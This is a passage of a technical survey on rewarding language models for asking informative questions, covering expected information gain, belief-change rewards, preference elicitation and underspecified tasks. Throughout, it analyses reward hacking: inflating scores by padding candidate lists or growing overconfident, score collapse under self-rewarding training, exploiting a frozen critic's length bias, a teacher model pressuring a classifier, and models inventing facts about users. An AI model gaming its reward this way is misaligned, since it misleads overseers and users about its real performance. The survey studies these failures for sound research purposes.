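The limit on total EIG assumes that the belief changes only when an answer arrives. In ASIG, the model being trained writes the list of candidates and renews it as the dialogue goes on. If Jₜ is the entropy that renewing the list adds after turn t, the average total becomes:

E[EIG₁ + … + EIGₙ] = H(T) − E[final entropy] + E[J₁ + … + Jₙ₋₁]

Suppose the answerer has said that the target is not a mammal. The eagle, duck, salmon and frog remain, with an entropy of 2 bits. The model now adds a penguin, a trout, a newt and eight more animals, and the entropy rises to 3.9 bits without any new answer. Adding candidates is often sensible, because the first list was too short. But if the model wrote 15 new candidates at every turn, twenty questions that each split them almost evenly would give a total reward of nearly 20 bits, although the list's entropy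 never exceeded 3.9 bits.

Training can also change the answer probabilities. The question about thrash and death metal had an EIG of 0.01 bits because the model was unsure what any of the five men preferred. If the model became certain, without evidence, that two of them preferred thrash and the other three did not, the same question would score 0.97 bits.

ASIG's design weakens the incentive for such changes. GRPO makes sampled text more or less likely, and in ASIG that text is the question, not the list of candidates or the answer probabilities. All eight continuations also start from the same dialogue, so none gets a higher reward by leaving uncertainty for later. Training therefore does not directly reward a change in the beliefs, which would be a side effect of learning to ask questions.

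Little prevents such a side effect, however. Many methods penalise a model for moving away from its original version, but Hartmann and colleagues set this penalty to zero. A model that is already overconfident about a topic will also score questions on it too highly, and training will favour those questions. This failure is possible for ASIG but has not been observed. Its success rate rose in all four of the twenty-questions comparisons, which is hard to explain by inflated scores alone.

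### Paying twice for the same belief

The belief-change reward has a similar limit, and clipping removes it. If bₜ is the probability of the true target after turn t, the unclipped changes add up to:

(log b₁ − log b₀) + (log b₂ − log b₁) + … + (log bₙ − log bₙ₋₁) = log bₙ − log b₀

When rises and falls in log belief both count, their sum depends only on the first and last beliefs and cannot exceed −log b₀. ΔBelief-RL counts only the rises, so its total is log bₙ − log b₀ plus the total size of the falls. If the belief goes from 10% to 40%, down to 10% and up to 40% again, the total is 2 bits when the falls count and 4 bits when they don't. Each further fall and recovery of the same size adds 2 bits to the ΔBelief-RL total.

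With the weights that Auzina and colleagues used, such a detour could increase the total reward. The reward uses natural logarithms and a weight of 0.1, so a fourfold rise adds 0.14, while the two extra turns subtract 0.05 each. If training added up the rewards of a whole game, any fall and recovery by a factor of more than about 2.7 would produce a net gain.

ΔBelief-RL compares rewards across games turn by turn instead of adding them up over a game, and each comparison affects only the words the model wrote on that turn. A question that lowers the model's belief in the correct answer therefore gets no credit when the belief later recovers. It usually scores below questions that raised the belief on the same turn in other games, so training discourages it. Because rewards are normalized within each turn, the model would not learn to maximise the sum of the belief changes even if they were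 unclipped.

A remaining weakness is that a question asked after the belief has fallen has more room to raise it than the same question in a game that went well. But a model cannot learn to cause the fall if the earlier turn receives no credit. Consistent with this, training made the games shorter and repeated questions rarer. Nobody has observed a model collecting rewards by repeatedly losing and regaining confidence.

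The wording of a question could also raise the model's belief in the target, even if the answer adds no information. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and ΔBelief-RL measures the probability of the target after both the question and the reply. Li, Wu and Meng's CIGAsk, the method for ambiguous questions about financial tables, avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the dialogue that both contain the question.

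Other methods keep the negative values that clipping discards. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), a model searching for a magazine retrieved a text about a song and received a reward of −0.915. Clipping at zero would have given this misleading text the same reward as one that had no effect. As a compromise, CIGAsk limits each change to between −0.5 and 2 natural-log units. A large fall and recovery still earns a net reward, but the limit of three questions per dialogue leaves little room for one. The reason to clip is practical, since ΔBelief-RL trained best with clipping.

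### What happens when models optimise their own scores

The clearest evidence of over-optimization comes from mathematics. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems without giving it the correct answers. In the main experiment, a solution earned a reward if it agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. At first this worked as well as training with correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

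The researchers tried four other rewards based on the model's confidence, and these also failed eventually. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the same tendency for majority votes, where the model converges on its most common answer even if that answer is false.

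These results apply only partly to questions. A belief-change reward uses the true target, so growing more confident in a wrong one earns nothing. EIG is easier to inflate because it is computed entirely from probabilities, without the target. A model that scores its own questions could raise its EIG by becoming more confident about how each candidate would answer. EIG does not reward confidence about the target, since an even split scores best.

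*InfoPO* (2026) describes another reward that needs no target. It measures how much a user's reply changes the probability of the model's next action. In principle, a reply that misleads the model could score as highly as a helpful one. The researchers found that high scores were concentrated on steps that mattered for the task.

The most direct test with questions is the CIGAsk experiment, in which answers got much worse when the model in training scored itself. The training reward in that run barely rose, from an average of 0.47 over the first 100 steps to 0.53 over the last 100. With a frozen scorer, the reward rose from 0.62 to 0.78. The self-scoring model had therefore not found an easy way to earn rewards. It seems more likely that it learned poorly because the scoring changed as it trained.

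### Frozen scorers and capped rewards

A frozen scorer is the best-supported remedy, since CIGAsk tested it against self-scoring with everything else unchanged. *EDIT* (2026), a method for training models to grade answers, also uses a frozen scorer, because a model that reports its own belief about the right mark could improve its reward by changing the report instead of grading better.

Freezing the scorer creates a new risk that its beliefs may stop resembling those of the model it guides. The EDIT paper reports an average divergence of 0.026 between the two sets of beliefs on 200 test cases (zero means identical), so the frozen copy was still a good stand-in.

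A frozen scorer keeps its errors, and a model can learn to exploit them. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a frozen critic's score depended partly on the length of the text, and that a model rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning. The researchers corrected the score for length and then gave a fixed reward of 1 for any score above a threshold, so raising the score further brought no extra reward. Wang and Lake's fixed reward for good Battleship questions works similarly.

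*CIGPO*, which rewards a model for reading useful documents, gives mixed evidence. The total gain measured by its frozen scorer was higher in runs that ended with a correct answer (4.06 natural-log units) than in the others (2.10). But between steps 100 and 200 of training, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0% and outputs in an invalid format rose from 4.4% to 12.3%, even though word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The weight of the information-gain reward was increasing at the time, but the experiment does not show whether that caused the decline.

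Scoring with a slowly updated copy of the model is a middle option between a frozen scorer and self-scoring. In ΔBelief-RL, it did poorly without clipping. *RLP* (2025) uses such a copy in pretraining, but only as a baseline. The reward is how much better the current model predicts the next word after reasoning than the copy does without reasoning, so the current model still scores its own reasoning.

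## Does the method work when the hidden thing is a person's preference?

In twenty questions, the answerer fixes the target before the first question, and every reply follows from it. A person who wants something to read has no such target in mind. Nobody can list all the tastes that person might have. Their answers can be graded or conditional ("sometimes", "it depends"), and they may choose differently when asked twice.

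People can be wrong about what they want, or work it out only when a concrete case comes up. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". This complicates EIG, because the formula assumes that a question reveals the target without changing it, and it complicates training, which needs something to check the result against. Researchers usually avoid this by inventing users whose preferences are written down in advance.

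### Weights on features

One way to define EIG over preferences is to turn a taste into a short list of numbers. In OPEN, the method that Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) present in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, GPT-4 first names ten features of news articles, such as whether the article discusses science. A reader's taste is a weight for each feature, and an article's appeal u is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The program then asks which of two options the reader prefers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for such comparisons, gives the probability that the reader picks A over B:

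P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

If two options appeal equally, a person is as likely to choose one as the other, and the choice becomes more predictable as the difference in appeal grows. The formula therefore includes noise, which the animal game lacks.

The belief is a large sample of possible weight lists, which Handa and colleagues call personas. Suppose there are only four personas, all equally likely, and each option has a single feature. The weights in this example are invented.

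| Persona | Science | Politics | Food | Travel | Chance of picking science over politics | Chance of picking food over travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Both questions divide the personas two against two, and both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit. But if the program knew the persona, only 0.28 bits of uncertainty would remain about the choice between science and politics, compared with 0.96 bits for food and travel. The EIG is therefore 0.72 bits for the science and politics question and 0.04 bits for the food and travel question. A reader who barely cares about food or travel gives a mostly random answer, but a method that assumed one true answer per persona would ignore this and rate the two questions the same. If the reader picks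 science, the probabilities of personas 1 and 2 rise to 47.6% each, and those of the other two fall to 2.4% each.

In OPEN, each option combines two of the ten features, which makes 990 possible comparisons. The program picks the comparison with the highest EIG, and GPT-4 puts it into words and adds an example article for each option. After the answer, the program reweights the personas and draws new ones similar to those that fit. Because the feature weights are added together, OPEN cannot represent a reader who likes science articles only when they are short. It also cannot discover an interest that GPT-4 left off the list of features.

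Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with real people, 39 to 48 in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The score measured how much and how quickly the program's predictions of those choices improved. OPEN scored highest, and two results help to explain why. Comparisons chosen by EIG worked better than comparisons GPT-4 wrote unaided when the weights made the predictions for both. The weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the answers to the same questions.

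GPT-4 learned far more from its own open-ended questions than from either kind of comparison, but not enough to outperform OPEN. A sentence about someone's hobbies can carry more information than a choice between two options, but OPEN cannot use such a sentence.

### Written profiles

Choudhury and colleagues test BED-LLM on film preferences without using a list of features. The target is a paragraph describing a user's taste. The model writes at least five such paragraphs as its belief set and proposes eight multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". It then estimates the probability that a user fitting each paragraph would choose each answer, and the program calculates EIG from those probabilities as in the animal game.

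The calculation doesn't require a measure of how similar two paragraphs are. If two paragraphs describe the same taste in different words, the model should predict the same answers for both, so distinguishing between them adds nothing to a question's expected information gain.

The researchers took the film ratings of 200 real people from the public MovieLens collection and had OpenAI's o3 model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model then played the user. The questioner asked five questions, and after each answer it recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. Full EIG led to higher ratings than prompting alone with every model tested, most clearly when the questioner and answerer came from different model families. Predictive entropy, which had helped a lot in the animal game, did not improve on prompting here, probably because many questions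 about taste have no definite answer.

Choudhury and colleagues plot the ratings and describe the gain as a "boost", and prompting was more competitive here than in twenty questions. The model that answered the questions also produced the ratings, using the same one-paragraph profile. The researchers had real people's ratings but used them only to write the profiles, so the test shows that the films suited the profile, but not whether they suited the real person.

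### Keeping the conversations that help

STaR-GATE trains the questioner, and it judges a conversation by what it does for the final response. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the questioner. The training loop works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of an invented person together with a request, such as which wine goes with steak, and writes a response tailored to that person. This is the reference response.
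2. The questioner sees only the request. It holds ten conversations, each with up to three questions, with Mixtral, a larger model that plays the person.
3. A frozen copy of the original questioner calculates how probable the reference response is after each conversation, and the program keeps the conversation with the highest value.
4. The current questioner writes its own response to the request, using the kept conversation.
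5. Training starts afresh from the original model and teaches it to produce the kept questions and that response. The new model becomes the questioner for the next round.

This is similar to the belief-change reward, because all ten conversations start from the same request, so the one that makes the reference response most probable also raised its probability most. It differs in that the target is a whole response, the score covers the conversation instead of a single question, and a frozen model does the scoring.

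The data are 25,500 pairs of a person and a request, with 500 held out for testing on new people and new requests. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The win rate fell to 65% when a smaller Mistral model played the user, and with Google's Gemma 7B it peaked at 62%. GPT-4's references were not essential, since the win rate after one round was 65% when Llama 3 8B took all three roles and 66% when GPT-4 wrote the references.

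A large part of this improvement seems to come from using the answers rather than from asking better questions, which matches the results of the imitation experiments with puzzles. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write responses from the trained model's conversations, these beat the original model's usual responses only 57% of the time after two rounds, and 50% after three. The questions did improve by the method's own measure, since the reference response became more probable after each round. But some of that rise was generic, because it also occurred, at a much lower level, when the replies came from the wrong person.

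STaR-GATE does not teach the model when to stop asking questions. The program sets the length of each training conversation at random, and in the tests it repeats the request to prompt a response. When the researchers left responses out of the training, the model lost the ability to respond and kept asking questions, and its win rate fell. When they trained it on GPT-4's reference responses, which contain details that the conversation never revealed, the model learned to make up facts about the user, and its win rate settled at 50%.

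In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) build their training data by working backwards from a complete user profile. They generate questions that the profile answers, then remove the answers one by one. The model learns to ask for the missing information.

### Rewarding curiosity about the user

Reinforcement learning can reward each turn for what it reveals about the user. ΔBelief-RL, which rewards turns for what they reveal about a secret word, also improved personalized advice. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea directly to personalization. A model plays a teacher, and a simulated student prefers to learn through either stories or hands-on activities. After every exchange, a frozen Gemma 7B model reads the conversation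 and estimates the probability of each learning style.

The researchers added different rewards to an outcome reward, which was the same for all students and measured the quality of the whole conversation. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare each trained model with one trained on the outcome reward alone.

| Added reward | Wins on personalization (%) | Wins on conversation quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
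| Rise in the probability of the true style | 75.25 | 40.25 |
| Rise in its logarithm | 74 | 57.5 |
| Probability of the true style, at every turn | 63 | 40.5 |

The second row is the belief-change reward without clipping, the only version that improved both measures. The third row rewards the level of the classifier's belief on every turn, so the total reward has no natural limit. Suppose the classifier starts at 50% and becomes certain after one question. The belief-change reward gives 0.5 once, however long the conversation lasts. The level reward, which Wan and colleagues measure from the 50% of a blind guess, gives another 0.5 on every further turn. This favors longer conversations, and conversations did grow longer during training.

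Rewards based on the classifier's entropy failed differently, because they increase with the classifier's certainty about the student whether or not it is correct. The teacher trained with such a reward was the best of all the teachers with students who liked hands-on activities and the worst with those who liked stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories and the teacher insisted on activities anyway. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tries to get the classifier to label the student as one type. Freezing the classifier did not prevent this, because it read the teacher's turns as well as the student's. The teacher trained on the outcome reward alone behaved similarly, so the entropy reward was not the only cause. Rewards tied to the student's true style corrected the problem, but the entropy reward did not.

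The task is very small, because the teacher only has to find out which of two equally likely learning styles the student has. That is 1 bit of information, and the teacher can get it by asking how the student likes to learn. Wan and colleagues also built a harder task, in which the right exercise plan depends on five of a person's 20 attributes, but a scripted agent achieved the 88% success rate they report for it. *RPS* (2026) uses a related reward in conversations with users who hold information back. The reward measures how far each reply moves the model's estimate of the hidden information towards the truth, and it is scaled so that late progress still counts.

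### Learning which preferences go together

Preferences are correlated, so a questioner can know a good deal about a stranger before asking anything. For example, someone who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn such correlations from complete profiles of many simulated users. Their method, CAPE, stores the correlations in a statistical model with about 12,000 parameters, asks a new user about five of 15 possible preferences, and predicts the rest. CAPE doesn't train a language model. For comparison, they also trained Llama 3.1 8B to ask the questions, using GRPO with an outcome reward.

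GPT-4.1 wrote the final responses in both cases and scored them on a scale where 0% is a response written with no knowledge of the user and 100% is one written from the full profile. Averaged over four sets of medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, CAPE scored 80.8% and GRPO 68.5%. Asking nothing and assuming that every user had average preferences scored 75.5%, more than GRPO. On the mathematical problems, the GRPO model asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

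CAPE's advantage comes mostly from its knowledge of the population. When it chose its five questions at random, it still closed 21% of the gap between average preferences and the full profile. Choosing them adaptively raised this to 24%, which saves the user about one question. Bose and colleagues also picked the selection rule separately for each set, using either EIG or the uncertainty of the answer, so the 80.8% can't be credited to EIG alone. The experiment isn't evidence against EIG as a training reward either, because GRPO used only an outcome reward. It does suggest that a questioner with a poor model of how preferences correlate will gain little from choosing its questions well.

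*VISTA* (2026) also learns from a population of survey respondents. It picks questions for what they reveal about a chosen set of the person's other answers, rather than about their taste as a whole, so it avoids asking about preferences that don't matter to the final prediction.

### Tests with people

BED-LLM's film test, STaR-GATE, CAPE and the curiosity reward all use simulated users, which have a fixed profile and will answer any number of questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could stand in for people by having it play invented characters. It did well at choosing articles and judging email addresses, but not at moral questions. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues let the simulated user elaborate on its answers, the GRPO model learned to make up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

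Li, Tamkin and colleagues ran the largest study of this question with people, dividing 388 participants among six methods. In three of these, GPT-4 asked participants questions for five minutes about articles they might read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions but did not calculate EIG. GPT-4 then predicted the person's answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled example articles instead. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, though the groups were too small to establish the difference on the moral questions.

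Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when the questions were yes-or-no. In Handa and colleagues' study, mental demand was about the same for all methods, so answering the more informative questions did not take extra effort. But when participants saw the comparisons as raw lists of features, without GPT-4's phrasing, predictions were significantly worse, and one person reported being "thoroughly confused".

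Participants' satisfaction is a less reliable guide to how well the questions worked. Those who answered GPT-4's own comparisons at first rated the questions as covering their preferences well, but that rating dropped sharply after they saw the test articles. Predictions based on their answers were no more accurate than those from other methods. Participants complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive, and one felt the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'". People were also poor at stating their preferences directly. When they ranked the ten features by importance, their rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's weights did. Part of this gap comes from reducing weights to a ranking, since a ranking derived from OPEN's own weights also predicted choices less well than the weights themselves.

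Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the conversation changes what people want. They compared the test answers of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a description, and found no shift. Comparing groups would miss changes in individuals that cancel out.

How much questioning people will accept seems to depend on the person. In a small study, *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to questions varied more between users than between tasks. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) includes these differences in the reward, using simulated users who want several questions at once, will answer only at the beginning, or want no questions at all. But simulating impatience may not be enough to teach a model to respect it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models trained with impatient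 simulated users showed no clear advantage when tested with such users.

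## Does the method work when a task is only partly specified?

People who ask for a chart, a program or a travel plan usually have firmer requirements than people who want a film recommendation, but they state only some of them. The target is then the full specification, meaning every choice the finished work has to get right. A model that guesses the missing parts can produce something that looks finished but is wrong. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) would succeed about 15 percentage points more often on underspecified goals if they received the information they ask for. The estimated benefit is smaller for violated constraints, perhaps because an agent seldom asks about a constraint it has no reason to suspect.

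Rewarding informative questions has improved results on incomplete requests in several experiments, all with models of four to eight billion parameters. The rewards are based on different definitions of information. None of the experiments tested whether the model avoids asking questions when a request is already complete.

### Three missing chart settings

Suppose a user writes, "Make a chart of our sales." The request leaves three settings open, and the program has these (invented) beliefs about them:

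| Missing setting | Possible values | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | week, month, quarter or year, 25% each | 2 |
| Chart type | bar 50%, line 25%, pie 12.5%, area 12.5% | 1.75 |
| Legend | yes 90%, no 10% | 0.47 |

If the settings are independent, the entropy of the whole specification is the sum of their entropies, 4.22 bits. "Which chart type do you want?" gains 1.75 bits whatever the answer, because any answer removes all uncertainty about the type. The information gain of such a question therefore always equals its EIG, whereas the gain from "Is it a cat?" depends heavily on the answer. "Do you want a bar chart?" has an EIG of only 1 bit. The legend question has less than a quarter of the EIG of the time step question, because the program could usually guess the legend correctly.

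Asking about the time step and the chart type together gains 3.75 bits, and "Please describe the chart completely" gains all 4.22 bits. The last question scores highest on EIG alone, although it leaves the user to specify the whole chart.

The sum is too high if the settings depend on each other. For example, if weekly figures almost always go into a line chart, the answer "by week" nearly determines the chart type too. A program that treats the settings as independent would still score a later question about chart type at 1.75 bits.

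### Entropy over diagram specifications

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, turned this calculation into a training reward for questions about scientific diagrams. Kobalczyk and colleagues could compare candidate programs by running them on a test case, but a diagram offers no such test. Sun and colleagues instead describe each diagram by a list of attributes, such as its layout, its colours and the connections between its parts. They estimated the probability of each value by counting how often it occurs in 1,000 diagrams from published papers. The reward for a question is:

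r = Σ H(Vᵢ)

The sum runs over the attributes that the answer newly settles, and H(Vᵢ) is the entropy of attribute i before the answer. Each attribute counts only once, so a model cannot raise the total by asking about an attribute that is already settled.

The training data came from dialogues in which a simulated user had the specification of a real diagram and answered questions proposed by several models. Each of the 11,851 examples contains a dialogue, a group of possible next questions and their rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these examples and named the resulting model Nous. They used an offline version of GRPO, which learns from a fixed set of questions instead of having the model write new ones during training.

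In the test, each questioner had to find out the specifications of 100 other diagrams and summarise them. Image generators drew diagrams from the summaries, and people compared the results in pairs. A separate drawing program produced diagrams that were scored for accuracy, completeness and readability, among other things. The preference column gives the share of comparisons each questioner won with one of two image generators.

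| Questioner | Questions | Total gain (bits) | Diagram score (0 to 1) | Preferred by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous, offline GRPO | 20.3 | 120.5 | 0.76 | 68 |
| Nous, online GRPO | 22.0 | 115.8 | 0.77 | 69 |
| Nous, DPO | 21.5 | 111.3 | 0.74 | 59 |
| Nous, imitation | 17.1 | 94.3 | 0.72 | 49 |
| GPT-5, prompted with examples | 22.6 | 93.5 | 0.65 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted with examples | 19.5 | 90.5 | 0.67 | 36 |

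The lead in total gain is unsurprising because Nous trained on it. The diagram scores and people's preferences are better evidence, and both favour the models trained with GRPO. Offline and online training gave about the same quality, but offline training took 28.5 hours instead of 93. Imitating the highest-scoring questions worked less well, as it had in Twenty Questions. The imitation model started fast, with 78.1 bits after five questions, but gained only 16 more before it stopped.

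Sun and colleagues also trained a version whose reward counted the attributes each answer settled, so settling the legend earned as much as settling the time step. That version asked only 13.6 questions, gained 97.1 bits and had a diagram score of 0.63. People preferred the entropy version's diagrams in 68% of direct comparisons and the counting version's in 28%. The entropy version had already gained 99.1 bits after ten questions, so its lead was not merely the result of asking more questions.

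However, this reward is noisy, like the belief-change reward. In one training example, "What is the primary scientific concept this diagram aims to illustrate?" earned 16.8 bits, while a nearly identical question earned 6.8. The difference must come from how much each reply mentioned or from how the program read it. This noise should partly cancel out over thousands of examples.

Ten people also used Nous to describe diagrams, answering in their own words. Nous needed 17.3 questions on average, fewer than with the simulated user, because people often mentioned several attributes in one reply. But they had the finished diagram in front of them, so the test does not cover users who are still working out what they want. Nous had a smaller advantage in a second domain, novel writing, where it reached 65.4 bits against 57.8 for a GPT model prompted with examples. Sun and colleagues suggest that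 language models already encode a lot about how stories are built, so asking questions adds less.

### Any hidden requirement counts

Few tasks come with a list of attributes and a thousand examples from which to estimate probabilities. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward that needs neither. Its writing tasks come from DOLOMITES, a collection based on 519 task templates by 266 professionals in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. The model sees the goal and the facts of a task, but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished text, which a simulated user can consult. The reward for a question is 1 if the simulated user would cite at least one hidden sentence in answering it, and 0 otherwise.

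The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that uses a critic. After up to five questions, GPT-4o wrote the text, and another model checked it against the hidden requirements. These are the average shares of requirements met:

| Questioner | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the reward | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, trained on questions from real meetings | 0.57 |
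| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, trained on invented dialogues | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on invented dialogues | 0.46 |

The gain over the prompted Qwen model was large in the humanities (0.71 against 0.45) and small in technology (0.53 against 0.48). Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of cases and those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 20%. But they had been told to favour questions that inspire new ideas, so this result doesn't show that the trained model's questions were easier to answer or more relevant to the requirements.

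A reward of 0 or 1 gives the same score to a question that reveals one minor formatting rule as to one that reveals the structure of the whole document. Huang and colleagues' definition also counts a hidden sentence that an earlier answer has already revealed, so a model could earn the reward repeatedly by asking the same question.

The choice of what to hide also affects the questions. Given a request to plan maths lessons for Year 2 pupils, the trained model asked how to create a flexible lesson framework that adapts to the pupils' understanding. The simulated user can answer this because the hidden text contains an expert's procedure, but a real teacher may expect the model to supply that expertise.

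### A change in the next action

*InfoPO* does without the hidden text too. It rewards a question if the reply makes the model's actual next action more probable than it would have been without the reply:

r = (1/L) Σ [log P(yₖ | reply) − log P(yₖ | no reply)]

Here y₁ to y_L are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the next action, and each probability also depends on the dialogue so far and the preceding tokens. For "no reply", the program replaces the reply with the words "No information found." If the user replies that they want sales by quarter, the next action might be a program that adds up sales by quarter, which would have been less likely without that reply.

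Apart from the division by L, the average reward equals the information the reply carries about the next action, whereas EIG measures the information it carries about the target. This holds if the "no reply" probability is an average over all possible replies. A fixed placeholder phrase only approximates that average, although using three other placeholders changed the scores by at most 6.5%.

The researchers also prove that a model cannot succeed reliably without such information. If there are M equally likely specifications and the model picks the wrong one with probability at most δ, the total information must be at least:

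log₂ M − H(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)

With eight possible specifications, a 90% success rate requires at least 2.25 bits of information. The proof shows that information is necessary for success, but not that it is sufficient, and the experiments illustrate the difference. The researchers trained two models on three collections of tasks that include travel planning, programming and customer service. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user.

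| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best other reinforcement learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Both rewards, fixed weighting | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO (both rewards, changing weight) | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Each number is the average of 13 scores on different scales, so it isn't a success rate. The programming results are easier to interpret. After training with InfoPO, 42.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's programs passed every hidden test, compared with 14.0% before training and 35.2% with the best other method. In customer service, InfoPO beat the best other method by only about one percentage point. Qwen3-4B trained with the information reward alone did no better than the untrained model.

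The last two rows differ in how they combine the rewards. GRPO gets no training signal from an outcome reward when all attempts at a task receive the same score. At first, this happened in 31% to 38% of groups on the first two collections and 76% in customer service for the larger model. InfoPO weights the information reward most heavily in such groups and less as the outcomes diverge. If one of five attempts succeeds, the weighting factor drops from 0.5 to about 0.3 with the settings for the first two collections, and almost to zero with those for customer service.

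The changing weight also made vague questions less common among the turns with the highest information reward. In the top 10% of turns, 58.8% asked for a specific detail, such as an order number, and 12.4% asked generic questions like "Could you tell me more?" With a fixed weight, 32.3% asked for a specific detail and 31.2% asked generic questions, and conversations grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns.

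A simulated user who is too forthcoming causes the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question for making the user's true goal more probable. When the simulated user revealed the goal even in reply to generic questions, the model tended to get the reward without learning to ask good questions. The researchers therefore trained it with a stricter simulated user, who gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

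### Equal bits, unequal importance

Suppose a company asks a program for a production plan and a short report about it. The program doesn't know the font colour or the budget limit, and considers four values equally likely for each. Both have an entropy of 2 bits, so asking about either would earn the same reward in Sun and colleagues' experiment. But the company can change a wrong colour in seconds, while a wrong budget limit may lead it to make the wrong products.

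Sun and colleagues leave their attributes unweighted because, they argue, entropy already gives more weight to attributes that vary more across diagrams. That is a sensible way to find out what the program can't predict, but colours may vary more than budgets without mattering more.

InfoPO's reward does not solve this problem either. If the next action is a program of 100 tokens and the reply makes a single token ten times as probable, the reward is 0.023 natural-log units, whether that token sets the font colour or the budget limit.

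Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, add importance to the score directly, as a rough stand-in for the value of information. SAILOR handles optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan, when the description omits some of the numbers. It selects questions by calculation and does not train a model to ask them. A language model first translates the description into a program for a mathematical solver and guesses the missing numbers. SAILOR then varies each guess, solves the problem again and measures how much the result changes. From this and related measures it calculates an importance s between 0 and 1, and scores each question as:

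score = (expected fall in entropy) × (0.5 + 0.5s)

If the budget limit has an importance of 1 and the font colour an importance of 0, their scores are 2 and 1, so the budget question comes first. But the formula can at most halve a score. With 32 equally likely colours instead of four, the colour question would score 2.5 and come before the budget question.

For continuous quantities, entropy also depends on the unit. SAILOR represents uncertainty about a number as a normal distribution, and for the same uncertainty about a budget, the entropy is 6.6 bits higher in cents than in dollars. Importance can only partly correct for such arbitrary differences.

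Sadeghi and colleagues tested SAILOR on 1,723 problems from seven collections after removing important numbers from the descriptions. A simulated user answered every question with the exact value. SAILOR found the correct optimal value in 27.0% to 87.6% of problems, depending on the collection, compared with 5.6% to 34.2% when it kept its initial guesses. It asked between 1.4 and 5.7 questions on average. Asking clearly helped, although part of the gain may come from a further step, where the language model revises its remaining guesses after an answer.

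Weighting questions by importance made no clear difference. The average over the seven collections was 66.4% with the weighting and 66.1% without it. When every problem counted equally, the version without the weighting was about 0.8 points ahead. The released software therefore turns the weighting off by default.

This is weak evidence against importance, because importance could make little difference in this test. The researchers had removed numbers that strongly affect the solution, so the problems were missing few trivial details like the font colour. SAILOR could also ask up to 30 questions, far more than it usually needed. If a program eventually asks about everything, the order hardly matters. A fairer test would hide trivial and important numbers together and allow only one or two questions.

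The language model's translation mattered far more than the order of the questions, since a correct budget limit does not help much if the program puts it in the wrong equation. On one collection of linear problems, replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the weaker GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of correct results from 87.6% to 44.4%.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model with a reward that depends partly on how important the missing information is. The researchers first measured which kinds of missing information most affected success on software tasks. A quarter of the reward depends on whether the model's questions concern those kinds. The rest rewards questions that a user can answer, that the request doesn't already answer, and that vary from one task to another. This approach requires many tasks with measurable outcomes but, unlike SAILOR's calculation, no mathematical solver.

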